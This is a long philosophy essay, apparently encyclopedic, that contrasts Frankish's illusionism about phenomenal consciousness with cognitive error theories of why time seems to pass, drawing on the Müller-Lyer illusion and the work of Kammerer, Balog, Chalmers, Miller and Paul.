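# Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness and Cognitive Error Theories of Experience

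## How perception, introspection and belief can each go wrong

Illusionism about phenomenal consciousness is the view that experiences only seem to have felt qualities, such as the reddish quality of seeing a tomato or the hurt in a toothache. Keith Frankish proposed the name in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), although Daniel Dennett had argued for a view of this kind since the 1980s. Illusionism is still a minority position.

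Cognitive error theorists respond differently to a similar problem. Suppose people say they experience some feature, but there are good reasons to doubt that it exists. A cognitive error theorist says that their experience never presented the feature and that they falsely believe it did. The most important example here is the passage of time, which many people say they experience. Miller, Holcombe and Latham (2018), in *Temporal phenomenology*, offer several hypotheses about how people could come to believe this without having any such experience.

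On both views, people are wrong about their own minds, so the two are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires a few terms, most of which one familiar drawing can introduce.

### The lines and the look of them

The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the fins looks longer, and it still looks longer to people who have measured it.

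When someone looks at the figure, we can distinguish four things: the ink lines on the paper, her visual experience of the lines, her introspective awareness of that experience, and her beliefs. She has introspective awareness when she attends to how the drawing looks to her and not just to the drawing. Some of her beliefs are about the lines ("they are the same length, I measured them"), and others are about her experience ("the one with the fins looks longer to me").

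The viewer's experience of the Müller-Lyer figure can be mistaken, unlike the lines themselves, because it represents them. What it represents to be the case is its *content*, in something like the sense in which a newspaper story has contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes an influential account on which an experience's content consists in the conditions under which the experience would be accurate. The viewer's experience would be accurate, or *veridical*, if one line were longer than the other. The lines are the same length, so her experience is inaccurate.

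The phrase "as of" lets us describe an experience without first deciding whether it is veridical. Kristie Miller (2019) explains in *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* that a mental state with content as of X represents things as though X were the case, which leaves open whether X is the case. The viewer has an experience as of unequal lines, but not an experience *of* unequal lines, because there are none on the page. An experience as of X is also an experience of X only if X exists and has the right sort of connection to the experience.

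### What makes an illusion more than a mistake

An illusion and a false belief both represent something that is not so, but an illusion can persist after the person learns the truth. The philosopher François Kammerer, in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, uses the Müller-Lyer lines to distinguish the two. Suppose someone who has not seen the drawing is told that its two lines differ in length, and believes it. She stops believing it as soon as she learns that the lines are equal. Someone looking at the drawing can learn the same fact and still see one line as longer.

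Kammerer's term for this stubbornness is *cognitive impenetrability*. A process is cognitively impenetrable when the information that a person has stored as beliefs does not affect what the process produces. This comes in degrees. Kammerer counts a process as fully impenetrable if an adult cannot change its output by learning something new, either on the spot or over a long period. He leaves aside whether learning in childhood could have made it different. (He also distinguishes rich illusions, where the impenetrable representation is incorrect, from sparse ones, where it is only incomplete and people draw the wrong conclusion from it.)

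Impenetrability gives a rough test for where an error lies. If a mistake persists even when the person knows all the facts, that is some reason to place it in perception, or in some other process that beliefs don't affect. If it goes away when the person learns the facts, it was probably a mistaken belief.

### Looking inward

The viewer can also turn her attention to the experience itself. *Introspection* here means any process that gives a person information about her own current mental states. Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, defines it more narrowly as an unmediated judgement about one's own current psychological state. The word "unmediated" excludes cases such as learning that you are angry from a friend's remark about your behaviour.

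The wider definition is safer here because illusionists have not settled what introspection produces. Frankish allows that it might lead directly to dispositions to make judgements about one's experience. An introspective error about an experience would then be hard to distinguish from a false belief about it. Frankish also allows that introspection might first produce representations of one's sensory states, perhaps rather like perceptions, on which the judgements rest. In that case, a person could have a misleading introspective representation and refuse to believe it, just as she can believe two lines are equal even though they look unequal.

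Introspection might be wrong about *phenomenal properties*, the supposed felt qualities of experiences in virtue of which there is something it is like to have them. Kammerer's examples are a visual sensation of green, the smell of honeysuckle, and the pain when a dentist touches a nerve. Suppose the Müller-Lyer lines are in red ink. The viewer's visual experience correctly represents them as red. When she attends to the experience, she will probably say that it has a reddish feel, and that this feel is part of what it is like to look at the page.

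Frankish defines "experience" by its function, as whatever mental state a sensory system directly produces, so that one can ask without contradiction whether experiences have phenomenal properties. The viewer has an experience of the red lines in this sense, because her visual system has produced a state that represents them. It remains open whether the state also has a reddish feel. If it has none but introspection represents it as having one, she is making an introspective error even though she sees the colour of the ink correctly. Frankish thinks this error would be as persistent as the Müller-Lyer illusion. Someone who became convinced that there are no phenomenal properties would still represent her experiences as having them when she introspected, and would still feel strongly inclined to judge that the feel is there.

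Many people will find it hard to believe that introspection could fail so badly. Bayne quotes Brie Gertler, who pinches herself, attends to the experience and finds it "nearly impossible to doubt" that it has a certain quality. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks such confidence is misplaced. He asks readers to picture the front of their house and answer questions about the image. Does the chimney stay vivid while you attend to the front door? Do the edges of the image have any colour before you think to give them one? If the image fades towards the edges, do the colours go before the shapes? These questions ought to be easy for someone who has the image in mind, but many people do not know how to answer them.

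Bayne replies that mental images shift with people's purpose in forming them, so people may hesitate because the image is unstable, not because they are bad at observing it. He adds that some cases are easy, and that generalising only from the hard ones is as unfair as generalising only from the easy ones. This seems reasonable. Hesitating about the edges of a mental image is very different from being wrong that a pinch has any felt quality at all. Still, Schwitzgebel's questions suggest that having an experience doesn't guarantee an accurate description of it.

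Bayne also distinguishes between *discriminating* a mental state, which means singling it out from the others one has at the time, and *categorising* it, which means identifying what sort of state it is. This distinction makes the illusionist's claim seem less implausible. A person can pick out a thing in the sky without identifying it as a bird, and perhaps she can pick out an experience while being wrong about its nature. Frankish grants that people recognise their sensory states when they occur, but argues that they misrepresent what the states are like.

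### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about experience

That leaves belief, where a good deal of the confusion starts, because the phrase "perceptual belief" has two meanings.

In the usual sense, a perceptual belief is a belief about the world that someone forms by perceiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who sees a ripe lemon in a supermarket and believes that a lemon is there. Miller also uses the phrase for beliefs that result from perceptual experience. But "perceptual belief" can also mean a belief about what one's perception presents. The shopper may believe that she is having an experience as of something yellow. This belief is about her, not the fruit, and could be true even if the lemon were wax.

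The cognitive error theories discussed here are named for false beliefs about what experience presents. People often also hold a matching false belief about the world, which an error theorist has to explain too.

Beliefs about experience and beliefs about the world usually occur together. Bayne calls an introspective judgement *scaffolded* when it comes with a disposition to make a corresponding judgement about the world. Someone who judges that she has a visual experience as of a red tomato in front of her is normally disposed to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the two kinds of belief can differ. A child who has never seen the figure wrongly believes that one line is longer, but is right that it looks longer. An adult who has measured the lines correctly believes that they are equal and that one looks longer, even though her experience still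 misrepresents their lengths.

Someone could be wrong only about how the lines look. A student who knows the Müller-Lyer figure by reputation might glance at a textbook copy whose printer has left off the arrowheads and fins. She experiences the two bare lines as equal, but writes in her notes that the lower one looks longer. Her experience is accurate, but she has formed a false belief about it from what she expected to see, which would be a cognitive error.

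One could object that her expectation may have changed how the lines looked, in which case the experience was inaccurate and her note was true. She would write the same words either way, so we can't tell from the note alone which description is correct. An error theorist needs another reason to say that the experience was accurate and the belief was false.

### Two uses of "it seems"

The word "seems" causes similar trouble. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm pointed out that verbs such as "seem", "appear" and "look" have more than one use. Brogaard (2013), in *It's Not What it Seems. A Semantic Account of ‘Seems’ and Seemings*, calls two of these the perceptual use, in which a speaker reports how an experience presents things, and the epistemic use, in which she reports what she is inclined to believe, given her evidence.

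The same sentence can be a perceptual report or an epistemic one. "John seems to be worn out" is perceptual if the speaker has noticed his greyish complexion and the dark circles under his eyes, and epistemic if she has only heard on the news that he landed no film roles this year.

Brogaard distinguishes the two kinds of seeming by whether they persist when a rational person learns that things are not as they seem. Someone who hears a flood warning on the radio may say that it seems we ought to evacuate. If the station then announces that the warning was a hoax, it will no longer seem so to her, if she is rational. But the finned line in the Müller-Lyer figure still seems longer after any amount of measuring. It is sensible to say of the lines, "They seem unequal, but they aren't", whereas it is very odd for someone whose evidence all points towards evacuation to say, "It seems we ought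 to evacuate, but we ought not to."

Philosophers disagree about whether "look" has a special sense reserved for describing experience. Brogaard (2014), in *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation*, reports that Michael Thau, Alex Byrne and Mike Martin all deny that it does. On Martin's account, someone who says that a half-submerged stick looks bent may only mean that it strikes her the way bent things normally do. The distinction needed here still holds, because the stick continues to strike her that way after she learns that it is straight.

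People also use "seems" about their own minds, as in "my headache seems to be getting worse", and here the ambiguity causes misunderstanding. When a cognitive error theorist says that it does not seem to us as though time passes, the claim sounds absurd to anyone who takes "seem" in the epistemic sense, since many people are inclined to believe that they experience time passing. Miller, Holcombe and Latham grant that many people judge that time seems to pass. The error theorist denies only that experience presents time as passing.

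Illusionists face a related misunderstanding when they say that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties. Frankish distinguishes two meanings of "seeming to have a greenish experience." It could mean having an inner experience with the same greenish feel, but that would include the very feel that illusionists deny. Illusionists mean only that one represents oneself, through introspection, as having a greenish experience, which one could do without having one.

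### Does the sun look as if it moves?

Sunrise is another example of how hard it can be to choose between illusion and cognitive error. People say the sun rises, although dawn comes because the Earth turns. Miller gives two accounts of this. People may have an illusory experience as of the sun rising. Or their experience may represent only that the Earth and the sun move relative to each other, which is true, and they misdescribe it because their language supplies words like "sunrise".

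The view from the ground is exactly what people would see if the sun stood still and the Earth turned, so it isn't obvious that the sun looks as if it moves. Astronomers still talk about sunrise, but this doesn't show whether they experience an illusion or are following a habit of speech, since either would persist despite their knowledge of astronomy.

Illusionism about phenomenal consciousness holds that experiences have no phenomenal properties and that introspection misrepresents them as having some. A cognitive error theory holds that experience does not represent the disputed feature and that people falsely believe it does.

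## What illusionism about phenomenal consciousness claims

Frankish introduces illusionism by comparing consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, we could accept that it was real and look for psychic forces, which would mean rewriting much of physics. We could also accept that it was real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or we could decide that it was a trick and try to find out how it worked.

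He thinks we have the same choice about phenomenal properties, because they also seem hard to fit into science. Philosophers often describe them as private, simple, impossible to put into words and *intrinsic*, which means that an experience has its feel in itself, whatever its causes and effects. Neuroscientists find nothing in the brain that looks much like this.

*Radical realists* accept that phenomenal properties exist and conclude that science needs a major addition. They include dualists, who think that phenomenal properties are non-physical. *Conservative realists* also accept that these properties exist but expect to explain them in physical terms, for example by identifying the feel of an experience with what the experience represents. Illusionists agree with radical realists about how strange phenomenal properties would be, and with conservative realists that science needs no major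 addition. They conclude that nothing has phenomenal properties.

Realists face the *hard problem* of explaining why brain processes come with phenomenal properties. Illusionists replace it with what Frankish calls the *illusion problem* of explaining why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why that impression is so powerful. A solution has to describe introspective states by their function, meaning their causes and effects, because appealing to how they feel would bring back the phenomenal properties that illusionists deny.

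Frankish has no detailed solution, but he expects the illusion problem to be easier than the hard problem. He borrows a joke from the conjuror James Randi, who said that if Uri Geller performed his feats by divine means, he was "doing it the hard way". The philosopher Jesse Prinz suspects that explaining the illusion may be no easier than explaining consciousness, and may take much the same resources. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) answers that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to fake it than to do it. That is true of stage magic, but a conjuror's audience already has experiences for the conjuror to work on. The illusion problem has not been solved, and it has not been shown to be easier than the hard problem.

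### Strong and weak illusionism

Many conservative realists agree that introspection misleads people about their experiences, but less badly than illusionists claim. They say that a pain has a feel, that the feel is a physical property, and that introspection makes it seem private or ineffable when it is neither. Frankish calls this *weak illusionism* and says that "weak realism" would be an equally good name. On his own view, *strong illusionism*, the pain has no feel at all, physical or otherwise. He uses "illusionism" alone for the strong view.

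Strong and weak illusionists both think that experiences have physical properties which introspection misrepresents. Frankish defines a *quasi-phenomenal property* as a non-phenomenal, physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. When someone looks at a tomato, her visual experience has a physical property, perhaps a very complicated one, that triggers an introspective representation of a reddish feel. That property is quasi-phenomenal redness. It is not itself reddish, and it poses no special problem for science. Strong illusionists say that introspection responds only to properties like this one, while weak illusionists have to say that it responds to something more.

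Frankish doubts that weak illusionists can say what phenomenal properties are beyond quasi-phenomenal ones. If they deny that the reddish feel is private, intrinsic or ineffable, they have to say what is left of it. They can't say it is whatever makes people think that their experiences have a reddish feel, because that is just quasi-phenomenal redness. Frankish has called the weak illusionist's properties "diet qualia" and quasi-phenomenal ones "zero qualia", *qualia* being another name for phenomenal properties.

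Frankish finds the same difficulty in specific physicalist theories. According to higher-order perception theory, for example, an experience is conscious because the brain perceives its own sensory states. He grants that people with such a brain might well believe that their experiences had an intrinsic quality. But in that case the theory explains why they believe in phenomenal properties without showing that their experiences have any.

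Schwitzgebel tries to supply the missing definition of phenomenal consciousness by giving examples. He lists clear cases of states that are conscious and states that are not, and defines the term as the most obvious feature that the conscious ones have and the others lack. Frankish likes this definition but thinks illusionists can accept it too, because the common feature might only be that conscious states dispose people to judge that those states have a feel.

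Prinz argues that a definition by examples is enough for realism. He says we learn words for feelings from examples, so if the examples share a physical property, our words refer to that property and phenomenal properties exist. Frankish replies that people can learn a word from examples and still build a description into its meaning. If the description is badly wrong, he argues, it is misleading to keep using the word.

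When scientists discovered that colours depend on the mind, they changed their idea of what colours are instead of concluding that tomatoes are colourless. Frankish admits that we could likewise revise our idea of phenomenal properties instead of denying that they exist, although he thinks this would cause confusion. Kammerer goes further in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) and says that for some theories, such as those of Derk Pereboom and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal.

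The disagreement is more than verbal when realists commit themselves to a property that could not be physical. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) puts this commitment at the centre of the debate. In 2016 he stressed how anomalous phenomenal properties seem, but he now thinks the main question is whether experiences are *irreducibly subjective*, that is, whether they have an aspect that exists only for the person having them and that no account of what the experiences do could capture. Physicalists who deny that experiences have such an aspect must then explain how they differ from illusionists.

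### What illusionists keep

Illusionists accept that people feel pain and see colours, though they are often taken to deny it. Frankish tries to prevent this misreading by starting with examples. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call "pain". Realists and illusionists can both point to that state, and to the states people are in when they smell gorgonzola or taste Marmite, and then disagree about whether those states are irreducibly subjective. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures.

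So illusionists accept that there are experiences, in the functional sense. Frankish's account of experiences has become more specific since 2016. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025) follows Dennett in comparing consciousness to fame. Light from a banana can set off reactions across many brain systems, including those for attention, belief, emotion, memory and speech, and can also affect heartbeat and breathing. On this account, the information about the banana is then "famous" in the brain, and the experience of seeing yellow is simply the sum of the reactions. Illusionists don't have to accept this, since they could deny that there are phenomenal properties and still think that the experience is the sensory state that starts the reactions.

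Illusionists also say that we have an inner life. In philosophy, a *zombie* is a creature physically identical to one of us but without phenomenal consciousness. Frankish accepts that we are zombies by this definition, but he rejects the usual further claim that a zombie would have no inner life, so that, as David Chalmers puts it, "all is dark inside". For an illusionist, having an inner life like ours consists in being aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of rich feels, and a zombie would be aware of its states in the same way.

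Frankish treats the phrase "what it is like" similarly. Most philosophers use it for phenomenal properties, but he thinks it also has a functional reading, on which an experience is like something for a creature if the creature represents the experience to itself. Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, asks where the illusion is if there is still something it is like to have experiences. Frankish answers that he is suggesting how people might come to think of their inner lives once they know a lot more about introspection, namely in the functional way, and isn't analysing what they mean by the phrase now. His suggestion is hard to assess because nobody can yet give people the detailed description that he thinks would change their minds.

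Illusionists also use people's reports about their experiences as evidence, but they don't take them at face value. Frankish imagines a theatregoer, Lucy, who says after a performance of *King Lear* that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional character's anguish, not about real anguish on the stage or the actor's gestures. Frankish thinks that ordinary talk about how experiences feel is similar, except that most people don't realize they are describing a fiction. On this view, scientists should treat the reports as fictions that contain clues about what is happening in the brain.

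Frankish even agrees that, in one sense, some of the reports can't be wrong. He describes a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the fire alarm is going off. The recording is always right, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Likewise, something's looking yellow consists in a reaction, and being disposed to say "that looks yellow" is part of that reaction.

Frankish avoids the older name for his view, "eliminativism", because it suggests that illusionists want to abolish talk of feels and reject everyday psychology along with it. The name also suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is simply a theoretical error. People usually give up a theory when they see what is wrong with it, but Frankish expects this illusion to persist even after people recognize it, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does.

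The illusionist Jay Garfield, who finds similar ideas in the ancient Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, seems to regard the illusion as purely cognitive, a mistaken belief that experiences have phenomenal properties. Frankish says this may be correct, but he thinks something more like perception might also be involved.

### Earlier illusionists

In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that experiences are brain processes, and Place called phenomenal properties "mythological". Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, says they proposed thinking of an experience simply as something going on in a person in certain circumstances. He credits them with seeing that this meant giving up the phenomenal way of thinking, which many later physicalists have tried to keep.

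Dennett compares what we find when we introspect to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine but show very little about how it works. Frankish also draws on Georges Rey, who thinks we begin with a functional concept of pain and then add the idea of an inner quality that causes pain behaviour. Rey likens us to a child in a dark cinema who believes the cartoon characters are real.

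The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey uses the Penrose triangle as an analogy. The figure looks solid but could not exist in three dimensions, though one can build an ungainly object that looks like it from the right angle. Humphrey suggests that certain brain states similarly look phenomenal only from the angle of introspection. He nevertheless refuses to call himself an illusionist, because he thinks that the name is bad politics and that sensations represent something real, namely how we evaluate what is happening to us. Pereboom is also more cautious than Frankish. He argues that introspection may present experiences as having qualitative natures that they lack, much as vision may misrepresent colours, but he defends this only as an open possibility.

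### The debunking argument

Chalmers set out a simple argument for illusionism, although he doesn't accept its conclusion. Frankish adopts it:

1. If we can fully explain people's beliefs about something by causes that have no connection with it, we have reason to discount the beliefs and regard the thing as illusory.
2. We can, in principle, fully explain people's beliefs about phenomenal consciousness without mentioning anything non-physical.
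3. So if phenomenal properties are non-physical, we have reason to regard them as illusory.

Most people apply the first premise to UFOs. If aircraft lights and weather balloons account for every sighting, the sightings are no evidence of alien spacecraft. Many dualists accept the second premise because they agree that physical causes are enough to explain everything we do, including what we say about consciousness, so a zombie would insist that it was conscious as firmly as we do.

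This version of the argument does not work against conservative realists, because they think that phenomenal properties are physical and may well be among the causes of our beliefs. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) considers a broader version, whose premise is that we can correctly explain why people believe they are conscious without appealing to consciousness, and whose conclusion is that these beliefs are unjustified. She accepts that the conclusion follows from the premise but denies that there is such an explanation.

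Her main point is that an explanation can involve something without using our ordinary word for it. An engineer could explain a flood using only facts about H2O molecules, and nobody would conclude that water wasn't involved. If a pain is a brain state, then a neuroscientist who explains our beliefs about pain by citing that brain state has explained them by citing the pain. We can't tell whether pains exist from the fact that the explanation leaves out the word "pain".

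I think Balog's objection succeeds against the broader version on its own. An illusionist can reply that the brain state has only quasi-phenomenal properties, and that Balog is not entitled to say it also has a feel. But this reply repeats the argument against weak illusionism. Illusionists don't need a debunking argument against physicalists if that argument works, and the debunking argument won't help them if it fails.

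Balog also doubts that we could explain these beliefs in *topic-neutral* terms, which leave open whether consciousness is involved. She imagines yogis who can pick out some of their own brain states directly, as they occur, although the states don't feel like anything. A topic-neutral description of how we think about our experiences would seem to fit the yogis as well. But the yogis aren't inclined to believe that these brain states are special or non-physical, so what they share with us can't explain why we believe this about our experiences.

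An illusionist could say the description needs more detail. Frankish thinks our concepts of experiences have more structure than they seem to, and may include an emotional component. He mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but don't find them unpleasant, and asks whether they have the same concept of pain as everyone else. If the yogis lack such a component, that might explain why they aren't puzzled. But nobody has yet fully worked out such an explanation, and Balog is right that the debunking argument relies on a promise about future science.

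Even if the argument works, it shows only that we have no good reason for our beliefs about phenomenal consciousness, and those beliefs could still be true. To reach illusionism, one also needs some reason to think that phenomenal properties are unlikely to exist.

### The argument from anomalousness

Frankish's other argument is meant to supply one, and it doesn't assume that phenomenal properties would be non-physical. It runs roughly as follows:

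1. Phenomenal properties seem anomalous. They resist physical explanation, and only the person who has them can detect them.
2. If something seems anomalous in this way and we could be mistaken about it, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
3. We could be mistaken about phenomenal properties.
4. So phenomenal properties are probably an illusion.

Dualists already defend the first premise by pointing out that no description of the brain seems to explain why pain hurts, and that zombies seem conceivable. Frankish thinks these considerations support illusionism at least as well as they support dualism.

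To support the third premise, he asks us to imagine a creature whose experiences have phenomenal properties but which never represents them to itself. It couldn't notice, remember, report or be upset by them. So phenomenal properties can affect our thoughts only if we represent them, and a representation can be wrong. We also can't use introspection to check its own accuracy. To the extent that we can check it, by examining the brain from outside, it seems to be wrong, because the properties it represents don't show up there.

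Balog's best objection is to the second premise. There may be another explanation of why phenomenal properties seem anomalous, one on which they are real and physical. Philosophers call this the *phenomenal concept strategy*, because it traces the puzzle to the concepts we use to think about our experiences. On Balog's version, when someone attends to her feeling of giddiness and thinks about how it feels, the giddiness itself is part of the concept she uses. She grasps what the feeling is like by having it, without learning anything about its causes or functions. So information about neurons will never seem to her to explain the giddiness, even if it is just activity in neurons.

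Frankish replies that this doesn't explain why people feel this resistance. We could have a concept of the same kind for a state that has no feel, such as a belief, and we would easily accept that the belief was physical. Balog's yogis seem to support him, since they think about their brain states directly and are not puzzled by them.

Balog can answer that the difference is in what the concept contains, which in our case is a feeling. She accepts that this explanation works only in phenomenal terms, and that it accounts for the gap between physical and phenomenal descriptions without closing it. That may satisfy a realist, but an illusionist will object that it explains the puzzle by appealing to what is in dispute.

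The argument then depends on which explanation is simpler, all things considered. Illusionists don't need to posit properties that seem inexplicable, but they have to give up something that almost everyone finds obvious. Balog says she would give up physicalism if she had to choose between it and consciousness. Chalmers has turned this reaction into an argument modelled on G. E. Moore's claim to know that he had hands. He argues that we obviously have phenomenal experiences, so illusionism is false, however good the arguments for it. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) defends illusionism by questioning whether the crucial premise of this argument has the kind of support its defenders need.

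### Does illusionism deny the data?

Chalmers also argues that phenomenal consciousness is itself one of the things a theory has to explain, not something we believe in because it explains our reports. On his view, a theory that leaves it out has failed, however well it explains what people say and do.

Frankish agrees that the reports are data but denies that we can take their truth as given. Scientists can revise any observation in light of a good enough theory, and he sees no reason to make an exception for observations about one's own mind. To rule out revision, a realist would have to claim access to phenomenal properties that leaves no room for error. Any causal process can go wrong, so this access could not depend on one. Many realists accept this and say we are *directly acquainted* with our phenomenal properties. On Chalmers's account, anyone who has a phenomenal property is thereby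 acquainted with it.

Frankish thinks that acquaintance raises serious problems. To think or talk about an experience we have to represent it, and we can misrepresent it, so our thoughts and words lack the certainty of acquaintance. Our reactions and associations, with which we are not supposed to be acquainted, also seem to affect what our experiences are like. And it is hard to see how a physical organism could be acquainted with anything in this sense, since information normally becomes available to an organism by being represented in it.

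Philip Goff points out that data needn't be certain, so realists could give up the claim to certainty and still treat consciousness as a datum. Frankish is happy with this, because illusionists can question a datum that isn't certain.

Prinz tries to give an account of acquaintance that physicalists can accept. In his view, a conscious brain state reveals itself to us just by being available to the rest of our thinking, without our having to represent it. Frankish replies that if a state representing a tomato is available to my thinking, I learn about the tomato, but he doesn't see how I learn anything about the state's own nature.

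Balog argues that when she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, she can't be wrong about what she is thinking, because the thought is part of her awareness of it. She thinks awareness of an experience contains the experience in the same way, which leaves no room for error. John Searle and others make the related objection that to seem conscious is already to be conscious. Frankish replies to such arguments that our sense of being directly acquainted with our experiences is itself part of the illusion.

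That answer is difficult to refute, though it may look too convenient. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, examines Anna Giustina's attempt. Giustina holds that we have a primitive form of introspection that gives us infallible knowledge of how our experiences appear. Beghetto argues that on one reading of "infallible", illusionism could still be true, and on the other, primitive introspection does not give us infallible knowledge. Beghetto concludes only that Giustina has not ruled out illusionism, not that illusionism is correct.

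Tartaglia, who thinks that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion but rejects physicalism, raises a different problem about evidence. If he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch, a physicalist illusionist will say that nothing red is there, but that he is inclined to judge that there is a red patch. Tartaglia objects that his judgement then has a cause but no evidence, and he compares it to the outbursts of someone with Tourette's syndrome. He adds that we built our physical picture of the world on experience, so if our judgements about experience are completely unreliable, we should have less confidence in that picture, and therefore in the case for illusionism.

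Frankish replies that only the apparent phenomenal aspect of experience is illusory. Someone who judges that she is seeing a red postbox can be right, even if she is wrong that her experience has a reddish feel. This seems to me a good answer to the worry about physics, because physics depends on judgements about things like postboxes and dials. It helps less with the red patch, where the illusionist has to accept that a judgement can seem to us to rest on the best possible evidence when it rests on none.

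### Pain

If pains have no phenomenal properties, they might seem to matter less than we thought. Kammerer, an illusionist himself, takes this worry seriously. In his example, which Frankish discusses at length, Piotr wakes up every night and spends an hour in excruciating pain, unable to move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten it. This is clearly bad, apparently because of how the pain feels. Kammerer then imagines a zombie Piotr, whose states have the same functions but no feel. His nights may be bad too, but Kammerer thinks it would be an "amazing coincidence" if they were exactly as bad. Since illusionists believe we are all like the zombie, they may have to change their minds about how bad pain is.

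Frankish replies that we imagine the two cases differently. For Piotr, we remember our own worst pain, while for the zombie we think of a few functional states, such as a desire for relief, and leave out nearly everything else. If illusionism is true, the pain we remembered was itself a very complex functional state, and Piotr and the zombie are equally badly off. Frankish thinks that pain is bad because of what it does to us: it takes over our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for it to stop. He also asks us to imagine Piotr having a pain with none of these effects, so that he isn't tense or afraid, doesn't want relief and doesn't even believe he is in pain. It is far from obvious that such a pain would be worse than having all the effects without the feel. A realist can still say that Piotr wants relief because the pain hurts, and that Frankish has mistaken our reactions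 to the badness of pain for the badness itself.

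## Three accounts of why time is said to seem to pass

Cognitive error theorists developed their view mainly to explain why people say they experience time passing. Many philosophers think that time does not pass, at least in the relevant sense.

In another sense, time obviously does pass. If you sat down at half past ten and it is now half past one, three hours have passed. *Against Passage Illusionism* (Miller 2022) calls the mere succession of events *anodyne passage*, and nobody in the debate denies that it occurs.

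If there is *robust passage*, there is an objective fact about which events are present, and that fact keeps changing. In *Temporal Experience*, Paul gives the example of a spinach leaf that goes from crisp to wilted. Everyone agrees that the leaf is crisp at one time and wilted later. Believers in robust passage think this description omits the fact that the leaf's being crisp was once present and then gave way to its being wilted. They usually add that this kind of change is more basic than any other, since a leaf can't wilt without getting older but could get older without changing in any other way.

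Philosophers who believe in robust passage are called *dynamists*, or A-theorists. *Non-dynamists* think that events are ordered in time only by being earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another. They accept that leaves wilt and balls roll, but think that a ball rolls just by being in different places at different times.

Their main reason is that robust passage does not appear in physics. *The Flow of time* (Hoerl 2023) quotes Hermann Weyl's line, "The objective world simply is, it does not happen." According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and neither is wrong. This makes it hard to fit a single objective present into physics, let alone a changing one. Dynamists reply that physics must be mistaken or incomplete. Philosophers also disagree about how much science can settle. Craig Callender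 argues that the debate over whether the past, present and future exist has lost touch with science, while Gołosz finds his arguments unconvincing and his conclusions too far-reaching.

### The argument from experience

Dynamists tend to remain confident even when they have no good answer to an objection. Braddon-Mitchell (2014), in *Against the illusion theory of temporal phenomenology*, suggests that this is because they think they can tell from experience that their view is true. He turns this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

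1. Perceptual experience represents time as robustly passing.
2. We should take what perception represents as strong evidence, unless there are powerful arguments against it.
3. There are no powerful arguments against robust passage.
4. So time probably does robustly pass.

Dynamists accept the whole argument. Passage illusionists accept that experience represents robust passage but reject the third premise, usually because of physics. They conclude that experience misrepresents time, much as it misrepresents the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines. Cognitive error theorists reject the first premise and think people are wrong only about what their experience represents.

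Despite its name, passage illusionism is not a kind of illusionism about phenomenal consciousness. Paul, a passage illusionist, says that we have a "redness quale" and even a "nowness quale". Hoerl's *Do we (seem to) perceive passage?* adds to the confusion by calling passage illusionism an "error theory", since it attributes an error to experience.

### Could anyone notice time passing?

Dynamists have the simplest explanation, that time seems to pass because it does. They still have to explain how we detect its passage. A scientist can study how an animal detects magnetic fields by changing the field and observing what happens in the animal's brain. Nobody can do this with robust passage, because if time passes, it passes everywhere and for everyone, and we can't stop it or speed it up.

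Huw Price and Simon Prosser raise a more basic problem. As Miller summarises their argument, our experience can be evidence of robust passage only if passage makes a difference to what we experience. But given what we know about physics, we couldn't detect passage. A person's brain would presumably go through the same states in the same order whether or not time robustly passed, so she would have the same experiences and say the same things about them. Robust passage therefore can't be a good explanation of her experience, even if it is real.

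Price and Prosser think our experience of passage would at best be like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which gives the right temperature on some days but is never evidence of it. Prosser further concludes that even if time did pass, our experience of it passing would be an illusion, because it would not track the passage.

Some dynamists could answer that without robust passage there would be no brain states to go through, since they think all ordinary change depends on it. Passage would then make an enormous difference, but it would make the same difference to everything that happens, most of which nobody experiences, so this does not explain how some experiences come to represent passage. A dynamist could also say that physics leaves out some influence on the brain, but then we would want evidence of that influence. I think the argument leaves dynamists with a serious problem, although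 it relies on physics being close to complete where brains are concerned.

### How the brain might create an illusion of passage

Miller thinks that passage illusionism was until recently the most common view among non-dynamists. Its best-known defenders are Robin Le Poidevin, L. A. Paul and Barry Dainton. They have to explain how and why we have such a persistent illusion. A false impression of passage is unlikely to have helped our ancestors survive, so passage illusionists usually treat it as a by-product of something that did, such as the ability to see things move. Le Poidevin thinks that we simply see time passing when we watch a second hand go round or sand fall through an hourglass.

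Paul's explanation starts from *apparent motion*. A dot flashes on the left of a computer screen, and then another flashes on the right. If the flashes are close enough together in space and time, people see a single dot moving across the screen, even when they know that nothing is moving. If the left dot is red and the right dot is green, the moving dot seems to change colour about halfway across. Something similar happens with touch. People who are tapped in quick succession at the wrist, then near the elbow, then on the upper arm feel as if something is hopping up the arm, including in places where nobody tapped them.

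According to Paul, the brain receives two static inputs and makes sense of the contrast between them by producing an experience of one lasting dot that moves and changes colour. This change has the same "animated" or flowing look as any other change we see. Film works in the same way, since a rapid series of still pictures looks like continuous movement.

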